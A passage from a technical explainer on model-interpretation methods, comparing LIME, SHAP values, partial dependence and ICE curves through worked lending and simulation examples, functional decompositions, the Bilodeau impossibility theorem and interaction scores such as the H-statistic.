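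Changing the width can even reverse the sign of a coefficient, as Garreau and von Luxburg found with a model fitted to data on wines. A reader who saw only one of the two explanations could not tell that the sign depended on the width. The width also affects explanations of linear models. In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg applied a version of LIME to the model 10·x₁ − 10·x₂, whose two slopes are the same size. At a width of 1, the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and at 0.53 the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

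That version weighted points by their ordinary distance from the case. Garreau and von Luxburg later showed that with the software's own weights, the width does not affect the coefficients of a linear model, but the number of bins does. For a case near the middle of evenly spread data, using five bins instead of four reduced every coefficient to almost zero, because the case then falls in the central bin, where the average prediction equals the average over the bins on either side.

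### Shapley values

SHAP starts from the average prediction and treats the case's features as becoming known one at a time. Suppose S is the set of features known so far. The value of S is the PD function of that set, evaluated at the case's own feature values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z)]

Here x_S stands for the case's values of the features in S, and Z for the other features, which vary over their marginal distribution. If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction. If S contains one feature, v(S) is the height of that feature's PD curve at the case's value. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the case's prediction.

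*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features. The average prediction is 5. The value is 10 when only feature 1 is known, 3 when only feature 2 is known, and 12 when both are known. The amount each feature adds depends on which one becomes known first.

| Order | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
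| Feature 1 first | 10 − 5 = 5 | 12 − 10 = 2 | 7 |
| Feature 2 first | 12 − 3 = 9 | 3 − 5 = −2 | 7 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The SHAP values are 7 and 0, and 5 + 7 + 0 = 12. For d features, the SHAP value of feature k is

φₖ = (1/d) × Σ [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The bracket is what feature k adds when the features in S are already known. C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S, so dividing by it gives an average for each size. There are d possible sizes, from 0 to d − 1, and the factor 1/d averages over them. In the example this gives ½ × (5 + 9) = 7 and ½ × (−2 + 2) = 0. Without the factor, the values would be 14 and 0, twice the amount to be explained.

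Every order begins at the average prediction and ends at the case's prediction, so its steps always sum to the difference between the two. The values are averages of these steps across orders, so they sum to the same difference. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* calls this property local accuracy and combines it with two others. A missing feature must get zero, and a feature's value must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set. The paper proves that only Shapley values have all three properties.

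The proof covers methods that use only the values of sets. Integrated gradients also uses predictions at points between the baseline and the case, and it can divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues compare it with Shapley values on a model that returns the smaller of two inputs. The baseline is 0 for both inputs, and the case has the values 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first input because only the smaller input limits the result. Shapley values give each input one half because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

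#### What a SHAP value measures

A SHAP value has the same unit as the model's output, which may be a probability or log-odds. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15% when the average is 10%. Age might contribute 2 percentage points, blood pressure 4, and current medications −1. Percentage points are easy to confuse with relative percentages. In a real case from the same primer, the SHAP values sum to −0.19, so the predicted risk is 19 percentage points below the average. The primer also describes this risk as about 36% lower than average, which is a relative difference.

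A SHAP value is a difference from an average, so in a linear model, a patient of exactly average age has a SHAP value of zero for age, however steep the slope.

A feature's attribution value is also not the change to expect if the feature were different, as the lending example showed. In Liu and colleagues' example, feature 2 gets a value of zero because its main effect of −2 cancels out half of an interaction of 4, the same kind of cancellation that Hiabu and colleagues warn about. Replacing feature 2 with other people's values would still lower the prediction from 12 to 10 on average.

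No other pair of numbers would avoid this problem, because replacing one feature lowers the prediction by 9, replacing the other lowers it by 2, and replacing both lowers it by only 7. Ancona and colleagues prove a similar result for five other attribution methods, including integrated gradients. The numbers these methods produce correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features only if the model behaves linearly. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* accordingly recommends SHAP and LIME for explaining why a patient received a prediction, and PD and ICE plots for showing how changing one variable affects predicted risk.

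### How software computes SHAP values

With 20 features there are more than a million sets, and each requires its own average over other people's records. Kernel SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore estimates the values from a sample of sets. It uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with inputs that record which features are known, but it weights a set of s features out of d by

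(d − 1) / [C(d, s) × s × (d − s)]

With ten features, a set of one or nine gets 70 times the weight of a set of five. Small sets show what a feature adds when it comes early, and large sets show what it adds when it comes late. The formula gives the empty set and the full set infinite weight, which forces the regression to match the average prediction and the case's prediction exactly. LIME has no such constraint, so its coefficients need not add up to the difference between those two predictions.

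For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm is much faster. Liu and colleagues report that the popular libraries XGBoost and LightGBM use a version that replaces the true PD functions with Friedman's shortcut. They prove that this version, like the shortcut, can give different results for two trees that make identical predictions, and that more data doesn't always remove the error.

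The error is large in the lending example. For the applicant with a low income and a large debt, the correct SHAP values are 11.5 points for debt and 14 for income. The shortcut gives 7 for debt and 18.5 for income if the tree splits on debt first, and 15.25 for debt and 10.25 for income if it splits on income first. Both pairs add up to the required 25.5, so checking the total would not reveal the error, even though the order of the splits changes which feature appears to matter more.

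A second version of TreeSHAP avoids this error by using real background records, but its running time grows with the number of cases explained multiplied by the number of background records. Liu and colleagues note that it uses at most 100 of those records for its estimates. Their algorithm, FastPD, processes the background records once and stores the results, so its running time grows with the number of cases plus the number of background records. FastPD computes the PD functions, which can then be used to produce both PD plots and SHAP values with little extra computation.

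### The background sample

The records that SHAP averages over are called the background sample, and they affect the result partly by setting the baseline that a prediction is compared with. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) uses a model that adds four features, and a case with the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against a background of zeros, the SHAP values are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Against 100 records drawn evenly between 0 and 10, they are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, because each of the case's values is below the background average. Both sets are correct, because each accounts for the difference between the prediction of 10 and the average prediction for its background, which is 0 in the first case and 20.36 in the second.

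The choice of comparison group also changes the loan applicant's explanation, so an explanation that doesn't name the group is incomplete. If she is compared only with applicants who have high incomes and small debts, whose predicted chance of default is 5%, her debt accounts for 15 percentage points instead of 11.5, and her income for 20 instead of 14.

The other effect is chance. The second set of values in the addition example would be exactly −4, −3, −2 and −1 with an unlimited number of random records, but it deviates slightly because the sample had only 100. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this noise in a neural network that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients. They drew 100 different background samples of each size and recomputed the SHAP values each time. The variance of the values for age fell from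 153 with 100 records, the number suggested in SHAP's documentation, to 11 with 1,000. The feature rankings also became more stable. The most and least important features kept their places better than those in the middle.

For one person, the noise can change all of the top-ranked features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on the same model and the same rejected loan application, with 100 background records each time. In one run, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history, so an applicant would get different guidance on what to work on depending on the run. This happened even though the model was highly confident in its prediction. The background may not be the only cause, since Kernel SHAP also samples the sets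 of features and Hwang and colleagues could not fully control that step.

A common way to reduce the noise is to replace the background records with a few cluster averages. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree more closely, but sometimes on values far from those obtained with the full training data. Using more records avoids that problem, but the amount of computation rises in proportion to their number.

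Not every study finds that the size of the background sample matters. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), which concerns a cement substitute made from slag, compared backgrounds of 50 to 200 records and got nearly the same ranking of features each time. But it ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value over a whole test set, and that average can be stable even when the explanation of a single case is not.

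## What can be proved about the relation between the two

A SHAP value is an average of differences between PD functions, so an exact formula must connect it to the PD plot. Hiabu and colleagues found one short enough to use by hand. They split the model into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each group of features. A PD plot shows one of these parts, and a SHAP value is a weighted sum of several of them.

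### Splitting a model into parts

Such a split, called a functional decomposition, is not unique without a rule for choosing it. In the model x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, the main effect of x₁ seems to be x₁ itself, which rises by 1 per unit. If both features are recorded with 1 added, as a = x₁ + 1 and b = x₂ + 1, the same model is 2·a·b − a − b. The main effect of the first feature now seems to fall by 1 per unit, although no prediction has changed.

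The rule that Hiabu and colleagues chose uses PD functions. For any set of features, the constant plus all the parts that involve only those features must add up to the PD function of that set. If an analyst starts with the smallest sets and works upwards, each step has only one unknown:

m₀ = average prediction

m₁(x₁) = PD(x₁) − m₀

m₂(x₂) = PD(x₂) − m₀

m₁₂(x₁, x₂) = PD(x₁, x₂) − PD(x₁) − PD(x₂) + m₀

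Every PD function includes the constant, so subtracting two of them removes it once too often, and the final term puts it back. This is the principle of inclusion and exclusion, familiar from counting people who belong to overlapping groups. For a set S of any size, it gives

m_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |U|) × PD_U

where the sum runs over every subset U of S, including S itself and the empty set, whose PD function is m₀.

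In the lending example, the average prediction is 14.5%, and the PD function is 25% for a large debt. For a low income it is 27.5%, halfway between the predictions of 15% and 40%, because half of all applicants have large debts. An applicant with a low income and a large debt has a prediction of 40%. Her main effects are therefore 10.5 points for debt and 13 for income, and the interaction is 40 − 25 − 27.5 + 14.5 = 2 points. The same arithmetic works for the other applicants:

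| Income, debt | Constant | Main effect of debt | Main effect of income | Interaction | Prediction | SHAP value of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, small | 14.5 | −4.5 | −7 | 2 | 5 | −3.5 |
| High, large | 14.5 | 10.5 | −7 | −8 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Low, small | 14.5 | −4.5 | 13 | −8 | 15 | −8.5 |
| Low, large | 14.5 | 10.5 | 13 | 2 | 40 | 11.5 |

A large debt lowers the prediction by 20 points more for a low earner than for a high earner. This difference shows up across all four rows because each PD average already mixes high and low earners, so the interaction in the last row is only 2 points.

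### What each explanation includes

For a single feature k, the rule gives the formula for a PD plot directly:

PD(x_k) = m₀ + m_k(x_k)

A PD plot for feature k is the main effect of k plus a constant, and it omits every interaction. An ICE curve is the sum of all the parts, with the other features held at the case's values. The parts that don't involve k only set the height of the curve, while the main effect of k and all the interactions involving k determine its shape.

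The SHAP value of feature k is

φ_k = m_k + ½ × (its two-way interactions) + ⅓ × (its three-way interactions) + … + (1/d) × (the interaction of all d features)

with every part evaluated at the case's own values. The fractions follow from the way SHAP reveals features in every possible order. A three-way interaction enters the running total only when the last of its three features becomes known. Each of the three comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the interaction. Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, prove the same formula from the properties of Shapley values. Features outside an interaction add nothing to it and so get nothing, while those inside it are interchangeable and must get equal shares.

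In the table above, the low earner's SHAP value for a large debt is 10.5 + ½ × 2 = 11.5 points. The high earner's is 10.5 − ½ × 8 = 6.5.

### One person, three answers

The formulas explain how a SHAP value can be zero for a feature that clearly matters, as it was for the case at (1, −0.7) in the model x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂. Both features are standardised, meaning that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of x₁·x₂ therefore equals the correlation, 0.3, and the average prediction is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The PD functions are x₁ and x₂, because setting one feature and averaging over the other makes the remaining terms vanish. The parts follow by subtraction:

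| Part | Formula | Value at (1, −0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Main effect of x₁ | x₁ − 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Main effect of x₂ | x₂ − 0.6 | −1.3 |
| Interaction | 2·x₁·x₂ + 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Prediction | x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂ | −1.1 |

The PD curve for x₁ has a slope of 1, so the average prediction would rise by 1 if everyone's x₁ went up by one unit. An official choosing a rule for a whole population might want to know this.

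This person's ICE curve, −0.7 − 0.4·x₁, has a slope of −0.4. The main effect contributes 1 to the slope, and the interaction contributes −1.4, which is twice this person's x₂. The ICE curve is the right one to use here because this person wants to know how changing x₁ would change this one prediction.

The SHAP value of x₁ is 0.4 − ½ × 0.8 = 0, and the SHAP value of x₂ is −1.3 − 0.4 = −1.7. Together they account for the difference between the prediction of −1.1 and the average of 0.6. The expected prediction rises from 0.6 to 1 if x₁ becomes known first, and falls from −0.7 to −1.1 if x₁ becomes known second. These two changes cancel, so zero is the correct share of the −1.7 gap for x₁ when neither feature has priority.

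Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because each rests on its own assumptions. That is true here, but misreading some of the three explanations can do more harm than misreading others. Suppose this person's x₁ rises from 1 to 2. The prediction falls from −1.1 to −1.5, yet the SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.3. Someone who tracked the SHAP value over time would conclude that the change had raised the prediction. In a model with two features, the slope of the SHAP value is always the average of the slopes of the PD and ICE curves, which here are 1 and −0.4, giving 0.3.

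### When the answers agree

A purely additive model has no interactions, so the fractions in the SHAP formula have nothing to multiply. All that remains is the main effect:

φ_k = m_k(x_k) = PD(x_k) − m₀

A person's SHAP value is then the height of the PD curve at that person's feature value, minus the average prediction. Everyone's ICE curve has the same shape as the PD curve, so an analyst could draw the PD curve by plotting many people's SHAP values against the feature.

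Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that this holds even when the features are strongly correlated. For observational SHAP values, which use conditional averages, it holds only if the features are independent. To check the result, they trained an additive model on Travel, a data set drawn from US census records, and computed SHAP values with the standard Kernel SHAP software. For a feature that encodes where people work, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's jagged curve.

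They also prove, more generally, that every way of averaging over unknown features corresponds to exactly one functional decomposition, provided that the value of a set of features depends only on the case's values for those features. Choosing between interventional and observational SHAP values therefore means choosing between two ways of splitting the same model. With conditional averages, the low earner with a large debt has main effects of only 1.5 points for debt and 5.5 for income, and the interaction is 18.5 instead of 2. Both splits add up to the same 40%, so calling the interaction small means little without specifying the split.

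Additive models can predict well in practice. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model with boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past cases. On four data sets, the additive models were fairly close in accuracy, although one of the other models was usually slightly better on the more complex data. The nearest-neighbour classifier relied on very complicated interactions and still tended to be less accurate than the additive model. A person's SHAP values don't reveal which kind of model produced them, because the same values can come from main effects alone or from interactions of any order.

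### Why SHAP values can't settle what-if questions

Even when the methods agree, a single SHAP value is less informative than a curve. In an additive model, the SHAP value gives the curve's height at one point, which is compatible with any slope. This is the idea behind the theorem that Bilodeau and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. It is linear if, in an additive model, it gives each feature the value it would get if that feature's term were the whole model. Interventional SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. In an additive model, the two properties imply that a feature's SHAP value must be its term at the case's own value minus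 the average of that term.

Three invented models show why this is a problem. Each predicts an applicant's chance of default and includes a term for how long the applicant has been a customer, divided into five equally common bands. The applicant in this example is in band 3. The table gives the percentage points each band adds to the prediction.

| Model | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 (hers) | Band 4 | Band 5 | Average | SHAP value |
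|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Q | 0 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| R | 20 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 14 | −4 |

Her SHAP value is the same under models P and Q, but moving to band 4 would raise her predicted risk under P and lower it under Q. Models P and R behave identically in bands 2 to 4, yet her SHAP value is positive under one and negative under the other. This difference in sign comes entirely from applicants in bands 1 and 5, who are irrelevant to her question.

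Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test, in which a rule turns SHAP values into an answer such as "her risk would rise". The rule's sensitivity is its chance of giving that answer when it is true, and its specificity is its chance of not giving it when it is false. Each has to hold for every model the user might be facing. A user who ignores the SHAP values and answers "rise" with probability p has sensitivity p and specificity 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a higher total.

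The core of the proof is that P and Q in the table have the same SHAP values, so any rule must treat them alike. If the rule returns "rise" with probability p, it is correct for P with probability p and for Q with probability 1 − p. Its guaranteed sensitivity and specificity therefore can't add up to more than 1.

This argument works only if the possible models include some that match near the case and differ further away. Neural networks are flexible enough for this, but linear regression models are not. The comparison data must also contain values outside the range the question covers, since the models differ only there. Finally, the user must have no information except the attributions. A user who knew the term was a straight line could calculate its slope by dividing the SHAP value by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Knowing only that the curve never changes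 direction would not be enough for an applicant in the middle, because a steep drop or jump at either end can shift the curve's average either way.

More data and computing time don't help, because the SHAP values in the table are already exact. Interactions aren't the cause either, because all three models are additive. The theorem also covers tasks such as algorithmic recourse (finding a change that would reverse a decision) and checking whether a model relies on a feature it shouldn't.

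#### Why an ICE curve escapes the theorem

The theorem limits what a user can infer from attributions, but an ICE curve requires no such inference. To find out what would happen in band 4, the lender changes the applicant's band to 4 and runs the model. The result is 2 points higher under P and R and 2 points lower under Q. Repeating this for every band produces the ICE curve. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct evaluation.

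An ICE curve evaluates the model directly, but it can miss an abrupt change between grid values, so any guarantee about the predictions there requires an assumption about the model. If the prediction can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the grid values are h units apart, a prediction between two grid values differs from the prediction at the nearest one by at most L × h/2. Testing changes to several features at once can require many evaluations, since ten values for each of six features make a million combinations. The applicant also needs either access to the model or a lender who will run it for her.

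A PD plot doesn't share this advantage for questions about one person unless the model is additive. In a non-additive model, very different ICE curves can have the same average.

### Replies from defenders of attribution

In the essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar argues that we shouldn't abandon an explainable AI (XAI) method just because it misleads in some scenario. He compares this to the electric shock he once got from poking a toaster with a spoon, which was no reason to give up toasters. In his experience, importance scores, PD plots and SHAP values usually give a coherent picture of a model, though he admits that this evidence is anecdotal.

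This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the theorem to mean that SHAP values are useless. The theorem concerns guarantees, and a rule that fails for a few odd models is not guaranteed, even if it works for nearly every real one. Model P, in which risk peaks sharply for customers of middling duration, would surprise most lenders. But the reply is weaker when the lender can check directly what band 4 would do for an applicant. That check takes one extra prediction, so the lender has little reason to rely on a SHAP value that is only usually right.

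Another reply is that attribution is meant for a different question and should be tested on that question. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) points out that the theorem assumes a fixed task. It reports tests that deleted or inserted parts of a language model's input in order of their attributed importance, to see how much the model's next-word prediction depended on them. The attribution ranking beat random orderings for 91% of the predictions in the deletion test and 78% in the insertion test. These results are compatible with the theorem because the tests measure which inputs the current output depends on. They don't show that the same scores would predict the effect of changing an input to some other value.

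*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) treats explanations as statistics of a function, comparable to the mean or correlation of a data set, whether or not they are useful to anybody. A mean can be correct and still contain no information about a trend. On this view, the theorem is a reason to state what a SHAP value summarises rather than to stop computing it.

Some researchers have instead designed methods that fall outside the theorem. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the theorem as a main motivation for a method whose scores don't have to add up to the prediction. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method for tracing a language model's output to its internal parts, is neither complete nor linear. It uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score changes only their sum. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025)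 keeps linearity but drops completeness as too restrictive. *VARSHAP* (2025) accepts that SHAP values can depend on how the model behaves far from the case being explained, and proposes a more local variant based on variance.

A method that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions may still be unreliable. The theorem doesn't apply to LIME, whose coefficients don't have to add up to any particular total, but the sign of a coefficient can depend on the width of the neighbourhood. Anyone proposing a new method still has to show that it works for a stated task.

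*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) instead divides up the change in prediction between the present case and a specified alternative, so the total is itself the answer to a what-if question. Ordinary SHAP values can do this too. For example, comparing the low earner with high earners who have small debts gave 15 points to debt and 20 to income. But ordinary SHAP values split the interaction equally, while the new method's split depends on which feature sets off the interaction earlier on the path from the present case to the alternative. With either split, the share for debt need not equal the effect of paying off the debt alone.

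*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit that applies to more than SHAP. When two features are closely correlated, one good model may rely mainly on the first and an equally good model mainly on the second. Rankings that are faithful to each model will then reverse the order of the two features, so a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked. The paper includes a proof in Lean, a computer proof checker, and states that the result is not a criticism of SHAP, which computes the correct values for each model. PD and ICE plots are subject to the same limit because they also describe whichever model the analyst fitted.

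### Reporting every part

Hiabu and colleagues propose reporting main effects and interactions separately, so that they don't cancel as they can in SHAP values. Liu and colleagues also recommend this over relying on PD plots and SHAP values. The person at (1, −0.7) would then see main effects of 0.4 and −1.3 and an interaction of −0.8, instead of SHAP values of 0 and −1.7, where the 0 comes from adding half the interaction to the first main effect.

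In a model of real bicycle rental data, Hiabu and colleagues found that whether a day was a working day had no main effect but interacted strongly with the hour. On working days, the model predicted more rentals in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. The combined effect of hour and temperature was also stronger on days off, which is a three-way interaction. A PD plot of the working-day variable would be flat, and a list of SHAP values would mix all these effects.

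A decomposition also lets an analyst delete separate parts of a model. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries of one unit per weekly hour worked, plus 20 units for men. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women worked 30. The fitted model's median prediction was 29.79 units higher for men. Retraining the model without sex left this gap unchanged, because the model could infer sex from hours. Deleting every part that involved sex instead reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units due to the difference in hours. Using the method this way assumes that the remaining gap is legitimate, which is a judgement about causes and fairness that cannot be derived from any decomposition.

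Listing the parts as numbers for one person does not avoid the impossibility theorem. In an additive model the parts are the SHAP values, so the applicant would see a 4 under either P or Q. The parts have to appear as curves and surfaces, which show what happens at other values. A reader with a complete set could reconstruct every PD plot, ICE curve and SHAP value.

#### How the number of parts grows

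The problem is that a complete set for d features has 2^d − 1 parts besides the constant, one for each non-empty group of features. Limiting the size of the groups reduces this number considerably, as the figures for 20 features show.

| Largest interaction included | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| None (main effects only) | 20 |
| Two features | 210 |
| Three features | 1,350 |
| Four features | 6,195 |
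| All 20 features | 1,048,575 |

The full decomposition takes less computation for models built from small trees, because each tree can only produce interactions among the features it uses. Hiabu and colleagues give the example of two trees, one using two features and the other using three different ones. Treating them as a single model of five features requires 31 averages, but treating each tree separately requires only 3 + 7 = 10. They consider the full decomposition computationally infeasible for models that lack this structure and have many features.

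Gevaert and Saeys tested how much accuracy SHAP values lose when larger interactions are left out. They approximated the main effects and interactions of gradient boosting models on five data sets, computed SHAP values from them, and compared the results with values from a standard sampling method. With only main effects and two-way interactions, R² (the share of variation that the approximation reproduces) was close to 0.9 or higher on most of the data sets. On the abalone (shellfish) data, R² kept rising as they added larger interactions.

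They conclude that most of these models contain almost no interactions among more than two features. The test is somewhat lenient, though, because SHAP gives each feature only a quarter of a four-way interaction. An ICE curve includes the whole interaction, so an error that barely affects the SHAP values could change the curve noticeably.

Training time rose steeply with the number of features allowed to interact. Models with interactions of up to four features took about 280 times as long to train as models with main effects alone on credit data with 20 features, and about 19 times as long on housing data with 10 features. On superconductor data with 82 features, Gevaert and Saeys included only pairwise interactions, which already took 40 times as long as main effects.

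Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate accurately, even when computing time is no obstacle. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover a checkerboard pattern, in which the output depends on several features jointly but not on any smaller group of them. With enough samples, they could measure a three-way pattern precisely. They could detect a seven-way pattern, but measuring it precisely would have taken a prohibitive number of samples. With too few samples, the estimates contained false main effects and false interactions among a few features, so an explanation with more terms could be less accurate than one with fewer.

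The proposal therefore suits models whose interactions mostly involve two or three features. An analyst can check this by subtracting the reported parts from each person's prediction. Since all the parts must add up to the prediction, the remainder is what the omitted parts contribute. If it is large, adding hundreds of small surfaces is unlikely to help a reader. To see how one person's prediction depends on one feature, a reader can use the ICE curve, which already includes the relevant interactions of every size.

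## Simulations with interactions

Researchers who simulate their own data know the true relationship, so they can check an explanation against it. Goldstein and colleagues did this to show how far a PD plot can mislead when features interact. They generated 1,000 cases with three independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and calculated the outcome as

Y = 0.2·x₁ − 5·x₂ + 10·x₂·(1 if x₃ ≥ 0, otherwise 0) + noise

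If x₃ is negative, the 10·x₂ term drops out and the outcome falls by 5 for every unit of x₂. Otherwise the slope is −5 + 10, so the outcome rises by 5. About half of the cases are in each group, so the two slopes average to about zero.

Goldstein and colleagues fitted a boosted tree model to these data. Its PD curve for x₂ is nearly flat, which suggests that x₂ hardly matters. They call that conclusion "plainly wrong" because a scatter plot of the raw data shows that x₂ and the outcome are related. In the ICE plot, the curves are nearly straight lines that rise or fall steeply.

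The average curve for x₃ is also flat. In the true formula, a case's prediction jumps from −5·x₂ to 5·x₂ as x₃ crosses zero, upwards if x₂ is positive and downwards if it is negative. In the derivative ICE plot, which shows the slopes of the curves, the fitted model's interaction appears at x₃ values between −0.025 and 0.025, very close to the true threshold. The same interaction affects x₂ at every value, so a derivative plot for x₂ would show slopes near −5 and 5 across its whole range.

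Goldstein and colleagues attribute the crossing curves for x₃ to interactions with both x₁ and x₂, but in their formula x₃ interacts only with x₂. The curves alone cannot show that x₂ is the only feature involved.

In another simulation, the data had no interactions (Y = x₁² + x₂ + noise), but the fitted model could include them. The ICE curves for x₁ were almost parallel parabolas, so the plot did not falsely suggest an interaction.

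### SHAP values for the same function

Goldstein and colleagues wrote before SHAP existed, but the SHAP values for their function follow from its formula. The derivation below leaves out the noise and uses the true function instead of their fitted model.

Let s be 1 if x₃ is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The function is then 0.2·x₁ + 5·s·x₂. The PD functions of x₂ and x₃ are zero everywhere, so neither feature has a main effect and the whole of 5·s·x₂ is an interaction. SHAP splits a two-way interaction equally, which gives x₂ and x₃ the same value:

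φ₂ = φ₃ = 2.5·s·x₂

For a person with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.8 and x₃ = 0.5, the model predicts 4, compared with an average prediction of 0. The features x₂ and x₃ each get a SHAP value of 2, but the person's ICE curves give different numbers.

| Change | SHAP value of the feature | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Set x₂ to 0 | 2 | −4 |
| Set x₃ to 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Set x₃ to −0.5 | 2 | −8 |

Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the prediction by 4, but a reader would infer no change from the PD curve and a fall of 2 from the SHAP value. Doubling the SHAP value would give the right answer here, but the reader cannot tell from a SHAP value of 2 whether it is half of an interaction or an entire main effect. For x₃, no multiple of the SHAP value would work, because the effect depends on whether the change crosses zero.

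### SHAP dependence plots

A single SHAP value cannot show how a feature's contribution varies, so analysts often plot the values for many cases. In a SHAP dependence plot, which Lundberg and colleagues proposed in 2020, each case is a dot, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In a model without interactions, the dots lie on a single curve. If dots at the same feature value have different heights, the feature interacts with another feature, unless the spread is noise from estimating the SHAP values.

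For x₂ in the Goldstein function, the dots would form an X with slopes of 2.5 and −2.5. The plot would therefore show the interaction that the PD curve hides, but its lines would be half as steep as the ICE curves. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) found the same halving in a neural network trained on a similar function, in which the slope of one feature is 3 or −3 depending on the sign of another.

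The plot for x₃ would be less informative. Since x₂ can be anything from −1 to 1, the SHAP values of x₃ would fill the whole band from −2.5 to 2.5 on both sides of x₃ = 0. The vertical spread would show that x₃ interacts with something, but the threshold would not be visible. Colouring the dots by x₂ would help, because dots with high x₂ would be at the bottom of the band to the left of the threshold and at the top to the right. In an ICE plot the threshold is visible without colour, because the curves jump there.

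The plots differ in this way because a dot shows a case only at its actual feature value, while an ICE curve follows the same case across other values. Neighbouring dots belong to different cases, which may differ in every other feature, so a line through them does not show what would happen if one case's value changed. Both plots become hard to read when several features interact at once. Herbinger and colleagues point out that colouring by one feature may then fail to reveal a clear pattern in either plot.

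### Measuring an interaction with one number

A model with many features has too many pairs to inspect one by one, so analysts also use scores to find the pairs worth plotting. The best-known score is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in 2008. For two features, it compares their joint PD function with the sum of their separate ones, after shifting each function so that its average is zero:

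H² = Σ [PD(xⱼ, xₖ) − PD(xⱼ) − PD(xₖ)]² / Σ PD(xⱼ, xₖ)²

Both sums run over the cases in the data. The numerator measures the interaction and the denominator measures the two features' main effects and interaction together, so H² is 0 if they don't interact and 1 if they have no main effects. In the Goldstein function, H² is 1 for x₂ and x₃ and 0 for the other two pairs.

Because H² is a proportion, it also depends on the main effects. Adding 10·x₂ to the Goldstein function would lower H² for x₂ and x₃ from 1 to 0.2 without changing the strength of the interaction. *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) demonstrated this with a simulation in which x₂ interacted equally strongly with x₁ and x₃. Shrinking the main effect of x₁ raised its H-statistic. In another version with small main effects, the H-statistic was close to 1 for both pairs, even though one interaction was twice as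 strong as the other.

Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, warn of a related problem. If two features have almost no joint effect, the denominator is close to zero, and small fluctuations in the numerator can produce a high H². They therefore drop the denominator and take the square root of the numerator's average over the cases, which is in the same unit as the prediction. For x₂ and x₃ it would be about 2.9, with or without the added main effect. Both this measure and H² are slow to compute, because the number of predictions for each pair grows with the square of the number of cases.

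#### Scores based on ICE curves

The standard deviation of a feature's PD curve can also serve as its importance score, with a flat curve scoring zero. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* proposes averaging the standard deviations of the ICE curves instead, so that rising and falling curves cannot cancel. The paper also reports how much these standard deviations vary from curve to curve. It tests the scores using 10,000 curves computed directly from the Goldstein function rather than from a fitted model.

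| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the PD curve | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Variation between the ICE curves' standard deviations | 0 | 0 | 1.449 |

For x₂, the ICE score is almost a thousand times the PD score. The two are equal for x₁, which has no interactions. The ICE score can never be lower than the PD score, because averaging curves can only reduce or preserve their variation. A gap between the scores always indicates an interaction.

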